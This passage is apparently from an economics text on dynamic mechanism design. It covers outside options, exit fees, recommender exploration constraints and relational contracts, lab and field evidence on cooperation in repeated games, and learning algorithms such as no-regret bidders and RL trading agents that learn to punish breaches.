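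Honest participants can also lose their deposits to false alarms, and a planner who keeps the forfeited money has a reason to claim breaches that never happened. Entry fees drive away people who already know they are unlikely to benefit, even if the fee is fair on average.

### What the pivot mechanism guarantees

The pivot mechanism needs no money up front and still makes staying worthwhile after every history. Bergemann and Välimäki define participant *i*'s outside option, $O_i$, as what *i* gets if it leaves for good and the planner follows the best plan for the others. The planner could also follow that same plan with *i* still taking part. The others would then get $W_{-i}$ and *i* would get $O_i$. The best plan for the whole group can't be worse, so

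$$W \ge W_{-i}+O_i, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad M_i=W-W_{-i}\ge O_i .$$

The payments leave *i* with exactly its marginal contribution $M_i$, so *i* never gains by leaving. This holds for any δ and whatever the others currently know. According to Bergemann and Välimäki, similar payments that Cavallo, Parkes and Singh proposed in 2006 made participation worthwhile only on average, as judged at the start.

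A single round can still be worse than leaving, as the first round is for bidder N in the leasing example. The guarantee also covers only the outside option in the definition. In the channel example, the pivot payments leave B with 0.20 a round, because it gets channel 2 for free. What B gets by leaving depends on what leaving means:

| What happens when B leaves | B's payoff per round |
|---|---|
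| B loses access to the channels and has no other network | 0 |
| B moves to a slower network | 0.20 |
| The planner gives up and all three users crowd onto channel 1 | 0.267 |
| B keeps its access and the planner goes on directing A and C | 0.40 |

If the planner controls access to the channels and there is no other network, B gets nothing by leaving, so it stays. If a slower network is available, B is indifferent between staying and leaving. Li and Duan compare their mechanism with the crowd, which gives B 0.267, so the 0.30 B gets under their mechanism is enough to keep it. But if B can leave the mechanism and keep using channel 1, neither mechanism keeps it, because a planner who can fine only members can't fine B after it leaves.

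### A right to leave in any round

Some contracts set the fee for leaving in advance. *On Incentive Compatibility in Dynamic Mechanism Design With Exit Option* (Zhang and Zhu, 2019) models a participant whose private state, such as its productivity, changes from round to round. In every round, the participant reports its state and decides whether to stop. In addition to payments based on the reports, the designer sets an amount ρ(*t*) that depends only on the round *t* in which the participant stops. This amount is an exit fee if negative and a reward for leaving if positive.

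The participant joins if it expects at the start to gain, and it stops as soon as continuing is worth no more than stopping. Zhang and Zhu prove that if a better state always makes continuing more attractive, the participant stops in the first round in which its state is at or below a threshold η(*t*). Raising ρ(*t*) raises the threshold, so the designer can influence when participants leave without seeing their states.

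In the channel example, B's estimate of channel 2 is its state. If the planner pays B 0.10 a round, the outside option is 0.20, and we ignore the value of future news, B leaves once its estimate falls below 0.10. With δ = 0.9, an exit fee of 0.50 is worth 0.05 a round, so B stays until its estimate falls below 0.05. An exit reward of 0.50 raises the threshold to 0.15. The fee makes joining less attractive, and the planner can collect it only from a deposit or from earnings it still owes B.

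The right to leave also creates new ways to profit from lying. A participant could report whichever state brings the best payment for leaving, then leave. Zhang and Zhu show that the one-shot deviation principle still holds, so it is enough to check single false reports, whether the participant then leaves or continues.

The threshold rule can fail when participants with the best prospects also get the best offers elsewhere. The weakest and the strongest may then leave while those in between stay, and a single exit fee will not separate those the designer wants to keep from the rest.

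### Partners who trade influence

Participants who cannot pay each other can trade influence over decisions instead. In *Outside Options and the Limiting Distribution of Power in Repeated Decision Taking*, Caro Burnett and Carrasco study two partners who must agree on a joint action in every round, where each privately learns its favourite action for that round. The best rule gives a partner with an extreme favourite more influence today and less later.

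Suppose each partner's favourite action is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each loses the square of the distance between the chosen action and its favourite. If the rule chooses the midpoint of the two favourites, each partner loses 0.042 a round on average. If one partner always decides, it loses nothing and the other loses 0.167, so the total loss doubles. When nobody can leave, the rule can keep reducing the future influence of a partner who has often had its way, until that partner expects to lose almost 0.167 a round. If both can leave and lose only 0.10 a round elsewhere, the rule can't raise a partner's expected loss above 0.10. A partner at this limit can't give up more future influence in exchange for getting its way now, so it has less say today than it would if it couldn't leave.

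Outside options also change who holds power in the long run. Carrasco and Fuchs showed in 2008 that when neither partner can leave, one eventually makes all the decisions. Caro Burnett and Carrasco prove that if both can leave, influence shifts back and forth forever and the initial balance of power eventually stops mattering. If only one can leave, that partner ends up making all the decisions.

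They also claim that outside options keep the partners' total payoff a fixed distance below the efficient level, however patient the partners are. This seems too strong. The partners could use Jackson and Sonnenschein's quotas in blocks of 100 decisions and start afresh after each block. With δ = 0.9999, the rest of a block can change a partner's average payoff by at most about 0.01, so a partner who expects to lose about 0.042 a round by staying would never leave if leaving meant losing 0.10. With longer blocks and more patience, the total gets arbitrarily close to the efficient level. The claim holds if one partner's outside option is better than what the efficient rule would give that partner.

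### Exploration that never falls below the default

The platform in the earlier road example sometimes sends a driver to road 2 even when it expects road 1 to be better. She might stop using the platform if she found out.

Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2019), in *Fiduciary Bandits*, require the lottery that picks each recommendation to be worth at least as much on average as the default, the option visitors would choose without the platform, given what the platform has learned so far. The road example breaks this rule. When road 1, the default, is worth 1, the platform still recommends road 2, worth 0.5 on average, one time in five, so the lottery is worth only 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

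In their example, three options have fixed but unknown rewards. Option 1 is equally likely to be worth any whole number from 0 to 30, option 2 from 0 to 20 and option 3 from 0 to 10. The averages are 15, 10 and 5, so option 1 is the default and the first visitor takes it. If it is worth more than 10, the platform is not allowed to try anything else. If it is worth 5 or less, the platform can try both of the others. If it is worth 8, the platform cannot send someone to option 3 with certainty, but it can choose option 2 with probability 0.6 and option 3 with probability 0.4, since 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8.

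Bahar and colleagues also consider a stricter condition, under which every option in the lottery has to match the default in expectation. This rules out option 3 when the default is worth 8. The stricter condition makes little difference in the example. Once exploration is over, visitors get 17.53 on average if the platform explores freely, 17.27 under the lottery condition, 17.26 under the stricter one and 15 without a platform. But in some cases with 30 options and rewards of up to 30, free exploration yields at least 19 times as much as the lottery condition allows.

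The platform has to plan its lotteries carefully, because it needs promising options to make up for trying unpromising ones. *Efficient Individually Rational Recommender System under Stochastic Order* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the default is worth 0 and four other options have averages of 2, 1, −1 and −2. If the platform tries the two promising options first and both turn out to be negative, it has to recommend the default forever. It does better to start with a lottery that picks the option averaging 2 a third of the time and the one averaging −1 otherwise, which is worth 0 on average, the same as the default.

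Finding one option worth *x* > 0 solves the problem, because the platform can then send each visitor to an untried option averaging −*m* with probability *x*/(*x* + *m*), and otherwise to the option it has found. With *x* = 2 and *m* = 1, this probability is 2/3, so the platform soon learns about every option. The 2019 method for finding the best lotteries takes time that doubles with each additional option. Bahar and colleagues reduce this to roughly *K* log *K* steps for *K* options. Their method works only if the platform can rank the unpromising options so that a higher-ranked one is at least as likely as a lower-ranked one to exceed any given reward.

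The lottery condition protects visitors, but they may still disobey. The first visitor knows that the platform has learned nothing yet, so she would refuse an option averaging −1. Both papers therefore include a version that hides each exploring visitor among many others who receive safer recommendations. As with the road example, hiding works only on people who come once. But if every round's lottery is worth at least the default, a B that always obeys does at least as well on average as one that always chooses the default.

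### Outside options that only their owners know

A planner who wants to match B's outside option has to know what it is. Suppose it is either 0.20 or 0.28, and only B knows which. The planner offers terms worth 0.21 a round. If B refuses, the planner concludes that the outside option is 0.28 and offers 0.28 from the next round on. If B's outside option is really 0.20, B loses 0.01 by refusing once and gains 0.07 in every later round. B therefore refuses in both cases unless it is extremely impatient, with a δ of 1/8 or less, and the planner learns nothing from the refusal.

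In *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*, Halac (2012) studies this problem for an employer and a worker. Courts enforce the worker's fixed wage but not the bonus, and only the employer knows whether its own outside option is good or poor. If the worker proposes the terms, the employer overstates its outside option to keep more of the gains, just as B does. If the employer proposes the terms, it understates its outside option instead, because a worker believes a promise of a large bonus only if the employer has a lot to lose by breaking it.

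The planner who promises B and C bonuses of 0.20 each, described earlier, faces the same difficulty. With δ = 0.7, it pays the bonuses, because its later profits are worth 0.47 today and withholding the bonuses would save only 0.40. If it could earn 0.10 a round by using the channels for something else, it would lose only 0.23 in later profits by withholding the bonuses, so it would withhold them. B and C can't tell from the promise whether the planner will pay, because a planner who meant to cheat would promise the same.

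If B and C think the planner will pay with probability *p*, each needs a promised bonus of at least 0.20/*p* to make obeying worthwhile. A planner with no alternative use for the channels will pay these larger bonuses once, to earn their trust, only if the total, 0.40/*p*, is at most 0.47. B and C must therefore be at least 86 per cent sure from the start that the planner will pay. If they are less sure, even this planner would not pay the bonuses.

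Halac proves that the terms an employer offers or accepts never fully reveal its outside option. The worker learns it for certain only when one kind of employer would break a promise that the other would keep, or reject an offer that the other would accept. If the employer proposes the terms and the worker trusts it enough, bonuses and effort may grow over time until the employer either breaks its word or has proved itself. With less trust, the employer promises only the small bonuses it would pay even if its outside option were good. In *Revealing the Value of Relationships*, Halac (2023) finds the same main lessons in a simpler two-period model.

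Companies sometimes replace implicit promises with guarantees. When workers at Eastman Kodak feared a takeover, the company introduced a formal plan that guaranteed severance pay. IBM instead abandoned its implicit no-layoff promise in the 1990s.

### Three questions for a reviewer

The term "individually rational" is imprecise on its own, and even "ex post" has several meanings. Bergemann and Välimäki use it to mean that staying is worthwhile after every history, while Bahar and colleagues use it to mean that every option the platform might recommend matches the default in expectation. A reviewer should therefore ask what the participant is comparing the mechanism with, when, and using whose information.

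| Mechanism | What is the outside option? | When does the comparison apply? | On whose information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Duan's channel payments | the crowd on channel 1 | every round | the user's own estimates |
| Dynamic pivot | the planner carries on without the participant | every round, after any history | everyone's current information |
| Zhang and Zhu | zero at the start, then the payments for stopping | on joining, then every round | the participant's |
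| Caro Burnett and Carrasco | a fixed payoff outside the partnership | after every joint decision | both partners know it |
| Bahar and colleagues | the default option | every recommendation, before the lottery | the platform's |
| Halac | a payoff that is either good or poor | every offer and every bonus payment | the employer's alone |

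## Testing whether people and learning programs respond to future losses

Every threshold for δ in the channel example assumes that B weighs what it gains today against what it loses later. Experiments can test whether real participants do this. The laboratory is the natural place to start, because the experimenter can set δ and knows exactly what a participant gains and loses from a breach.

### Games with a random end

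The usual experiment is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two people choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Payoffs are scaled so that each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 + *g* and the other loses ℓ. After each round the game continues with probability δ, which both players know. The harshest response to a defection is to defect forever, which reduces the defector's payoff from 1 to 0 in every later round. Cooperation can therefore last only if δ is at least *g*/(1 + *g*), the deterrence threshold with certain detection. User B's case, with an outside option of 0.20, corresponds to *g* = 1 and a threshold of 0.5.

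*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 32 combinations of δ, *g* and ℓ. Nearly all the participants played at least seven games, and 1,030 played at least fifteen. The table shows how many cooperated in the first round of a game.

| Game | δ below the threshold | δ at or above the threshold |
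|---|---|---|
| 1st | 34% | 51% |
| 7th | 14% | 49% |
| 15th | 17% | 53% |

People cooperate more when the threat of losing future rounds is large enough, as the theory predicts, and the difference in cooperation doubles with experience. But even above the threshold, only about half cooperate.

Experience matters even more when δ changes a lot. For a game with *g* = ℓ = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.33, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increases cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent in the first game, but from 20 to 81 per cent in the fifteenth. Experiments in the 1970s and 1980s, in which people played only one game per treatment, found weak effects of δ. Participants in a real mechanism may likewise have only one long relationship with the planner and behave like beginners.

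The threshold leaves out the loss ℓ from cooperating with someone who defects, and this turns out to matter. In four treatments with *g* = 1 and δ = 0.75, well above the threshold of 0.5, between 40 and 59 per cent of participants cooperated in their seventh game if ℓ was at most 1. When ℓ was 8, none did. To see why, suppose the other player either always defects or cooperates until somebody defects. Cooperating then pays only if the other player is cooperative with probability at least

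$$\frac{\ell}{2+\ell},$$

which is 1/3 if ℓ = 1 and 0.8 if ℓ = 8. Dal Bó and Fréchette find that cooperation rises as this required trust falls, mainly when it is below one half. B similarly needs to trust the planner to keep paying it, and a larger penalty for disobedience doesn't provide that trust.

Some people might not behave as the theory predicts, even against a predictable opponent. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against robots. Some made mistakes, which were related to their cognitive skills, and others had a persistent bias towards cooperation.

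Another test compares games that end at random with games of a fixed length. If everyone knows the last round, cooperation should unravel from the end. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó found more cooperation in games with a random end than in fixed-length games of the same expected length. But a later experiment with contributions to a shared fund found no difference in average contributions, although they fell more between the first and last rounds when the length was fixed.

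Future losses could have a stronger or weaker effect in most mechanisms than in these experiments. The effect could be stronger because a planner can announce a penalty and build it into software, whereas two players who punish each other have to guess each other's plans. It could be weaker because laboratory participants know δ, see every breach and know their own payoffs, whereas B has to estimate its payoffs and the planner may miss B's breaches.

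### Partners who can be dropped

In many relationships, the threat is to trade with someone else. Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004), in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, set up a laboratory market in which nobody enforced the quality of what the seller delivered. Most trades began with private offers to a chosen partner, and buyers ended the relationship when quality was poor. In successful long relationships, quality was high and the traders shared the gains generously.

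In that market, workers outnumbered firms, so a worker who lost a job might not find another. The same researchers then made workers scarce in Brown, Falk and Fehr (2008), *Competition and Relational Contracts*, where ten firms competed for seven workers over 15 periods. A firm offered a wage and asked for a level of effort between 1 and 10, but the worker could choose any level after accepting. Each unit of effort earned the firm 10 and cost the worker money, so the worker always saved money by shirking.

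Effort was high for most of the experiment and fell sharply towards the end. If everyone cared only about money and knew this about everyone else, workers would choose the minimum effort in period 15, since they would have nothing left to lose. By the same reasoning as in the channel example with a public end date, they would also choose it in every earlier period.

Brown and colleagues used a control treatment to find out how much of this effort came from the prospect of future dealings. They gave everyone a new identification number each period, so firms couldn't recognize workers they had hired before. Effort was much lower and didn't fall sharply at the end. Workers could still choose to be fair in this treatment, so fairness alone can't explain the difference.

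A worker who shirked could easily find another firm, but workers still feared being dropped because firms paid proven workers more than outside firms offered. A worker who gave the maximum effort could be almost certain of another high offer from the same firm. The extra 0.05 a round that the planner could pay B would work the same way.

The experiment can't show that a known end date is harmless. Brown and colleagues explain their predictions partly by assuming that some workers are fair. Because firms can't identify these workers, selfish workers have a reason to behave like them until near the end. A population of profit-maximizing programs might contain no fair workers. Wu (2020) also finds in laboratory data that a history of cooperation can influence promise-keeping at least as much as the conditions on δ and on self-enforcement do.

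### Rose exporters on Valentine's Day

Outside the laboratory, researchers have to infer the value of a relationship from the temptations the parties resist. Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015) did this in *The Value of Relationships* for Kenyan exporters who sell roses to foreign wholesalers. Courts can't easily enforce these deals, because roses spoil quickly and nobody can prove later what condition they were in. Around Valentine's Day, exporters are tempted to sell at the Dutch flower auctions instead, because auction prices are high while the price in a direct relationship stays fairly stable.

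*The value of international business relationships*, from Microeconomic Insights, explains the method with the example of an exporter that delivers roses to a wholesaler for $10,000 when they would have brought $25,000 at auction. The exporter gives up $15,000, so the future of the relationship must be worth at least that much to it.

The buyer is also tempted, since it could take the roses and refuse to pay. If *q* is the quantity, *w* the agreed price and *p* the auction price, the seller gains (*p* − *w*)*q* by selling elsewhere and the buyer gains *wq* by not paying. Adding the two conditions gives

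$$\delta S \ge pq,$$

where *S* is what both sides together would lose in later rounds if the relationship ended. Customs records give the quantities and auctions the prices, so the most tempting week of each season gives a lower limit for δ*S*. That week was Valentine's week in about 40 per cent of the relationships. In the season before January 2008, the average lower limit was 3.8 times a relationship's average weekly revenue. The exporter's own part was worth at least 1.6 weeks.

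These figures would hold even if the future was worth far more than the temptation. To test whether the value of the future actually limited trade, Macchiavello and Morjaria studied periods when auction prices were unexpectedly high. If a relationship already trades as many roses as its future value can support, *pq* can't rise, so a 1 per cent higher price must reduce the quantity by about 1 per cent. They estimated a reduction of 0.94 per cent, which is close to the prediction but imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 1.7.

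The method can't separate patience from profit, because a patient exporter in a modestly profitable relationship and an impatient one in a lucrative relationship can have the same δ*S*. It also covers only relationships that were still operating, so it provides little evidence about those that ended because the temptation was too great.

### When both sides learn how reliable the seller is

Macchiavello and Morjaria found that older relationships were worth more, even when they compared the same relationship at different ages. A relationship's value would not depend on its age if everything about it were known from the start. Their explanation is that buyers and sellers both learn whether the seller is reliable.

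In their model, a reliable seller can always deliver, while an unreliable one fails with probability λ in each period. Neither side knows at first which kind the seller is. If they start by thinking that it is reliable with probability θ₀, then after τ deliveries without a failure the probability is

$$\theta_\tau=\frac{\theta_0}{\theta_0+(1-\theta_0)(1-\lambda)^\tau}.$$

With θ₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, it rises to 0.74 after ten deliveries and 0.995 after fifty. The relationship's expected future value grows, so the seller has more to lose by cheating.

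Macchiavello and Morjaria used a crisis to test this explanation further. After Kenya's disputed election in December 2007, violence kept workers away from many flower farms. Firms in the affected regions reported that, on average, half of their workers were missing, and none of the 74 firms surveyed had anticipated the crisis. Exporters could not supply every buyer. Some hired extra security or set up camps for their workers to keep up deliveries.

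Exporters gave priority to relationships of medium age over very new and very old ones. A new relationship isn't yet worth much, so an exporter loses little if it ends. In an old one, the buyer already trusts the exporter and will blame the violence for a missed delivery. Suppose a reliable seller fails to deliver 10 per cent of the time and an unreliable one 19 per cent, given the effort the exporter makes during the crisis. A missed delivery then lowers the buyer's confidence that the exporter is reliable from 0.74 to 0.60 after ten earlier deliveries, but only from 0.995 to 0.990 after fifty.

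The threat of losing a good reputation is therefore weakest in new relationships and in long-established ones. Participants who are almost sure of the other side's good opinion may take less care when a failure has an innocent explanation, even though their relationships are the most valuable. The crisis provides stronger evidence than the price data because the exporters didn't choose when it happened. But it shows only that deliveries followed the pattern the model predicts, not what buyers believed.

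### Testing whether today's bid changes tomorrow's price

Data from a running system can also show whether the rule itself gives participants worse terms later for being honest today. An advertiser can test this with its own bids. In 2019, Yuan Deng and Sébastien Lahaie proposed such tests for display advertising, based on two conditions. Bidding honestly must be best within each auction, and an honest bidder's expected gain must not depend on its past bids. If both hold, the advertiser can't gain by lying, whatever its δ, so the tester doesn't need to know δ.

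The following procedure tests the second condition, which a seller with learned reserve prices is likely to violate:

1. Choose auctions in which the advertiser knows what winning is worth to it. Divide them into segments that the seller could price separately, such as combinations of a website and a city.
2. Assign half of the segments at random to a low-bid group. For two weeks, bid 70 per cent of the value in these segments and the full value in the others.
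3. For the next two weeks, bid the full value everywhere. In each auction, record the value minus the price if the advertiser wins, and zero if it loses.
4. Compare the average gain of the two groups in the second period only. A higher gain in the low-bid group means that past low bids have made honest bidding more profitable.
5. Swap the groups and repeat, with shorter and longer low-bid periods, to see how quickly the seller reacts and how long the effect lasts.

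If the low bids reduce the reserve price from 0.5 to 0.378, as in Kanoria and Nazerzadeh's example with two bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an honest bidder's average gain per auction rises from 0.083 to 0.113. Gains in individual auctions have a standard deviation of about 0.15, much larger than this increase, so the advertiser needs nearly 600 auctions in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the 5 per cent level. It needs nearly 60,000 per group to detect an effect a tenth as large. Auctions in the same segment share a reserve price, so the advertiser also needs many segments and should compare segment averages.

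If the seller sets one reserve price for the advertiser across all segments, low bids in one group lower prices in both, so comparing the groups does not reveal the effect of bidding low. The advertiser can instead randomize over time. It bids low in all segments or honestly in all segments for a few days at a time, in random order, and compares honest periods that follow low bids with honest periods that follow other honest periods.

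To test the first condition separately, the advertiser randomly lowers some bids by a tenth and compares gains in the same auctions. In a second-price auction with no reserve, against one honest rival whose values follow the same distribution, lower bids reduce the average gain slightly, from 0.167 to 0.165. If winners pay their own bids, an honest bidder gains nothing, and bidding a tenth less raises its average gain to 0.03.

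These tests examine the seller's rule, not how bidders respond to it, and a rule can reward lying for years without anybody noticing. A test that finds no effect rules out only effects large enough to detect with the available auctions, and its result may no longer apply if the seller changes its algorithm.

### Programs that respond only to the past

A program that bids or chooses channels may not calculate a continuation value. Many programs follow a no-regret rule, like the pricing algorithms described earlier. A common type, called mean-based, adds up what each action would have earned so far and rarely plays one whose total is far behind the best, so future losses don't affect its choices until they occur.

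Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, show how an employer can exploit this. In their example, a project's success is worth 1 to the employer, and the agent has three levels of effort:

| Effort | Cost to the agent | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| High | 1/2 | 1 |

An employer who never changes the payment does best by paying either 1/3 or 2/3 for a success, and earns 1/3 per round in both cases.

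Suppose instead that there are 1,000 rounds and the employer pays slightly more than 2/3 for the first 500, then nothing. The agent chooses high effort in the first half, and both medium and high effort build up a total of about 83. When the payments stop, high effort loses 1/2 in every round and soon falls behind. Medium effort loses only 1/6, so its total takes 500 rounds to reach zero. The agent therefore keeps working at medium effort, unpaid, until the end. The employer earns about 417, compared with 333 under the best fixed payment, and the agent ends up with about zero. A participant who looked ahead would stop working as soon as the payments stopped.

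This trick works less well for an employer who doesn't know when the relationship will end. If the same arrangement went on for 2,000 rounds, the agent would stop working around round 1,000, and the employer would earn about 0.21 per round instead of 0.33. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that with enough uncertainty about the length, any guaranteed advantage over the best fixed contract becomes arbitrarily small. A more sophisticated kind of learner, the no-swap-regret learner, can't be exploited even if the employer knows the length. For each action it has played, it checks whether it would have done better by always playing some other action in its place.

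A mean-based program may fail to respond to a threat even after the planner has carried it out, which is the opposite of the problem with unpaid promises. Suppose the planner excludes B for two rounds after each breach, and B earns its outside option of 0.20 in each of them. If B disobeys whenever it can, it earns 0.40 once and then 0.20 twice, an average of 0.267 a round, which is less than the 0.30 from obeying. But an ordinary no-regret rule compares actions round by round, taking the planner's behaviour as given. In the round when B disobeys, obeying would have earned 0.10 less. In the two rounds of exclusion, B's choice doesn't affect its payoff. Disobeying therefore produces no regret under this rule, and B continues to disobey.

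Policy regret takes the planner's response into account. It compares what B earned with what B would have earned if it had always obeyed and so never been excluded. B's policy regret here is 0.033 a round. Camara, Hartline and Johnsen point out in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* that assuming low ordinary regret means assuming a participant is clever enough to learn well but unaware that its actions affect what others do later. A participant that takes this effect into account can easily have high ordinary regret, as B would if it obeyed to avoid exclusion.

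Camara and colleagues avoid the problem with mechanisms that use past events only if they were outside the participant's control. Ordinary and policy regret are then the same, so the designer can assume low regret without assuming that the participant is naive. Such a mechanism can't punish anyone in later rounds, but a fine in the same round still works on both kinds of participant. Even a mean-based B learns to obey if the fine is more than the 0.10 it gains by disobeying.

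These results are theorems about classes of algorithms, not observations of programs in use. A designer who doesn't know which kind of program it faces could set the same-round fine high enough to deter a program with δ = 0, and treat later penalties as extra deterrence.

### Agents that learn to punish

Programs trained on the total result of a sequence of actions can learn to take later losses into account, and some learn to impose such losses on each other. In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) trained pairs of trading agents that each had to sell 100 units of the same asset in ten steps. Every sale lowers the price for both. Their combined result is best if both spread their sales evenly over the ten steps, but each has an incentive to sell early, before the other pushes the price down. The agents saw past prices and their own past trades within the current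 sequence, but not each other's trades.

The agents learned with a standard reinforcement-learning method that credits each trade with everything earned afterwards in the same sequence. After 40,000 practice sequences, both agents in all ten pairs had lower costs than in the competitive equilibrium, though not as low as with perfectly even selling. They hadn't been told to cooperate and couldn't communicate.

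Koulouris and Campajola then checked whether the threat of a response sustained the arrangement. They trained a new agent against a fixed copy of the average learned schedule, and it found a selling schedule that lowered its costs. A breach would therefore be profitable if the other agent didn't react. Next, they went back to the original pairs, stopped all learning, and forced one agent to make the first trade of the profitable schedule. From the second step on, that agent returned to its learned behaviour.

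If the other agent kept to its usual schedule, a forced breach lowered the offender's cost by an amount *G*. If the other agent reacted as it had learned to, it sold more in steps two to five, which raised the offender's cost by an amount *H* compared with no reaction. *H* exceeded *G* in all 10,000 comparisons, so every breach raised the offender's cost overall. The punishing agent's own average payoff hardly changed, whereas the planner gives up 0.4 a round by returning the users to the crowd. Some nearby schedules would have earned the punishing agent more and hurt the offender less.

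During training, first trades close to the profitable breach became more common until around sequence 18,000, then declined. Koulouris and Campajola interpret the decline as deterrence taking hold. But the training method reduced the random variation in the agents' trades over the first 30,000 sequences, so at least part of the decline could have happened without deterrence. The forced breaches are better evidence because they show that the response makes a breach unprofitable, whatever caused the decline.

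The test covers only one breach, by one of two agents in the first step, in a market with almost no random price movement. Selling one extra unit lowers the later price by 0.001 from a starting price of 10, so in a normally volatile market an agent might not be able to tell a breach from a random price change. The planner has the same difficulty with A's failed messages. Koulouris and Campajola propose testing stronger price noise next.

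Calvano and colleagues found similar behaviour in a simulated market in 2020. Simple pricing programs responded to a forced price cut with a temporary price war, then gradually returned to high prices. Learned punishment can work against a designer, because participants can use it to enforce agreements such as keeping bids low in an auction. Sivachandran and Paleja reported in 2026 that they weakened it by penalizing pricing programs during training for changing their behaviour in response to a rival's past actions, and by adding artificial experiences in which breaches went unpunished. The programs then colluded less and retaliated less when a rival stopped colluding.
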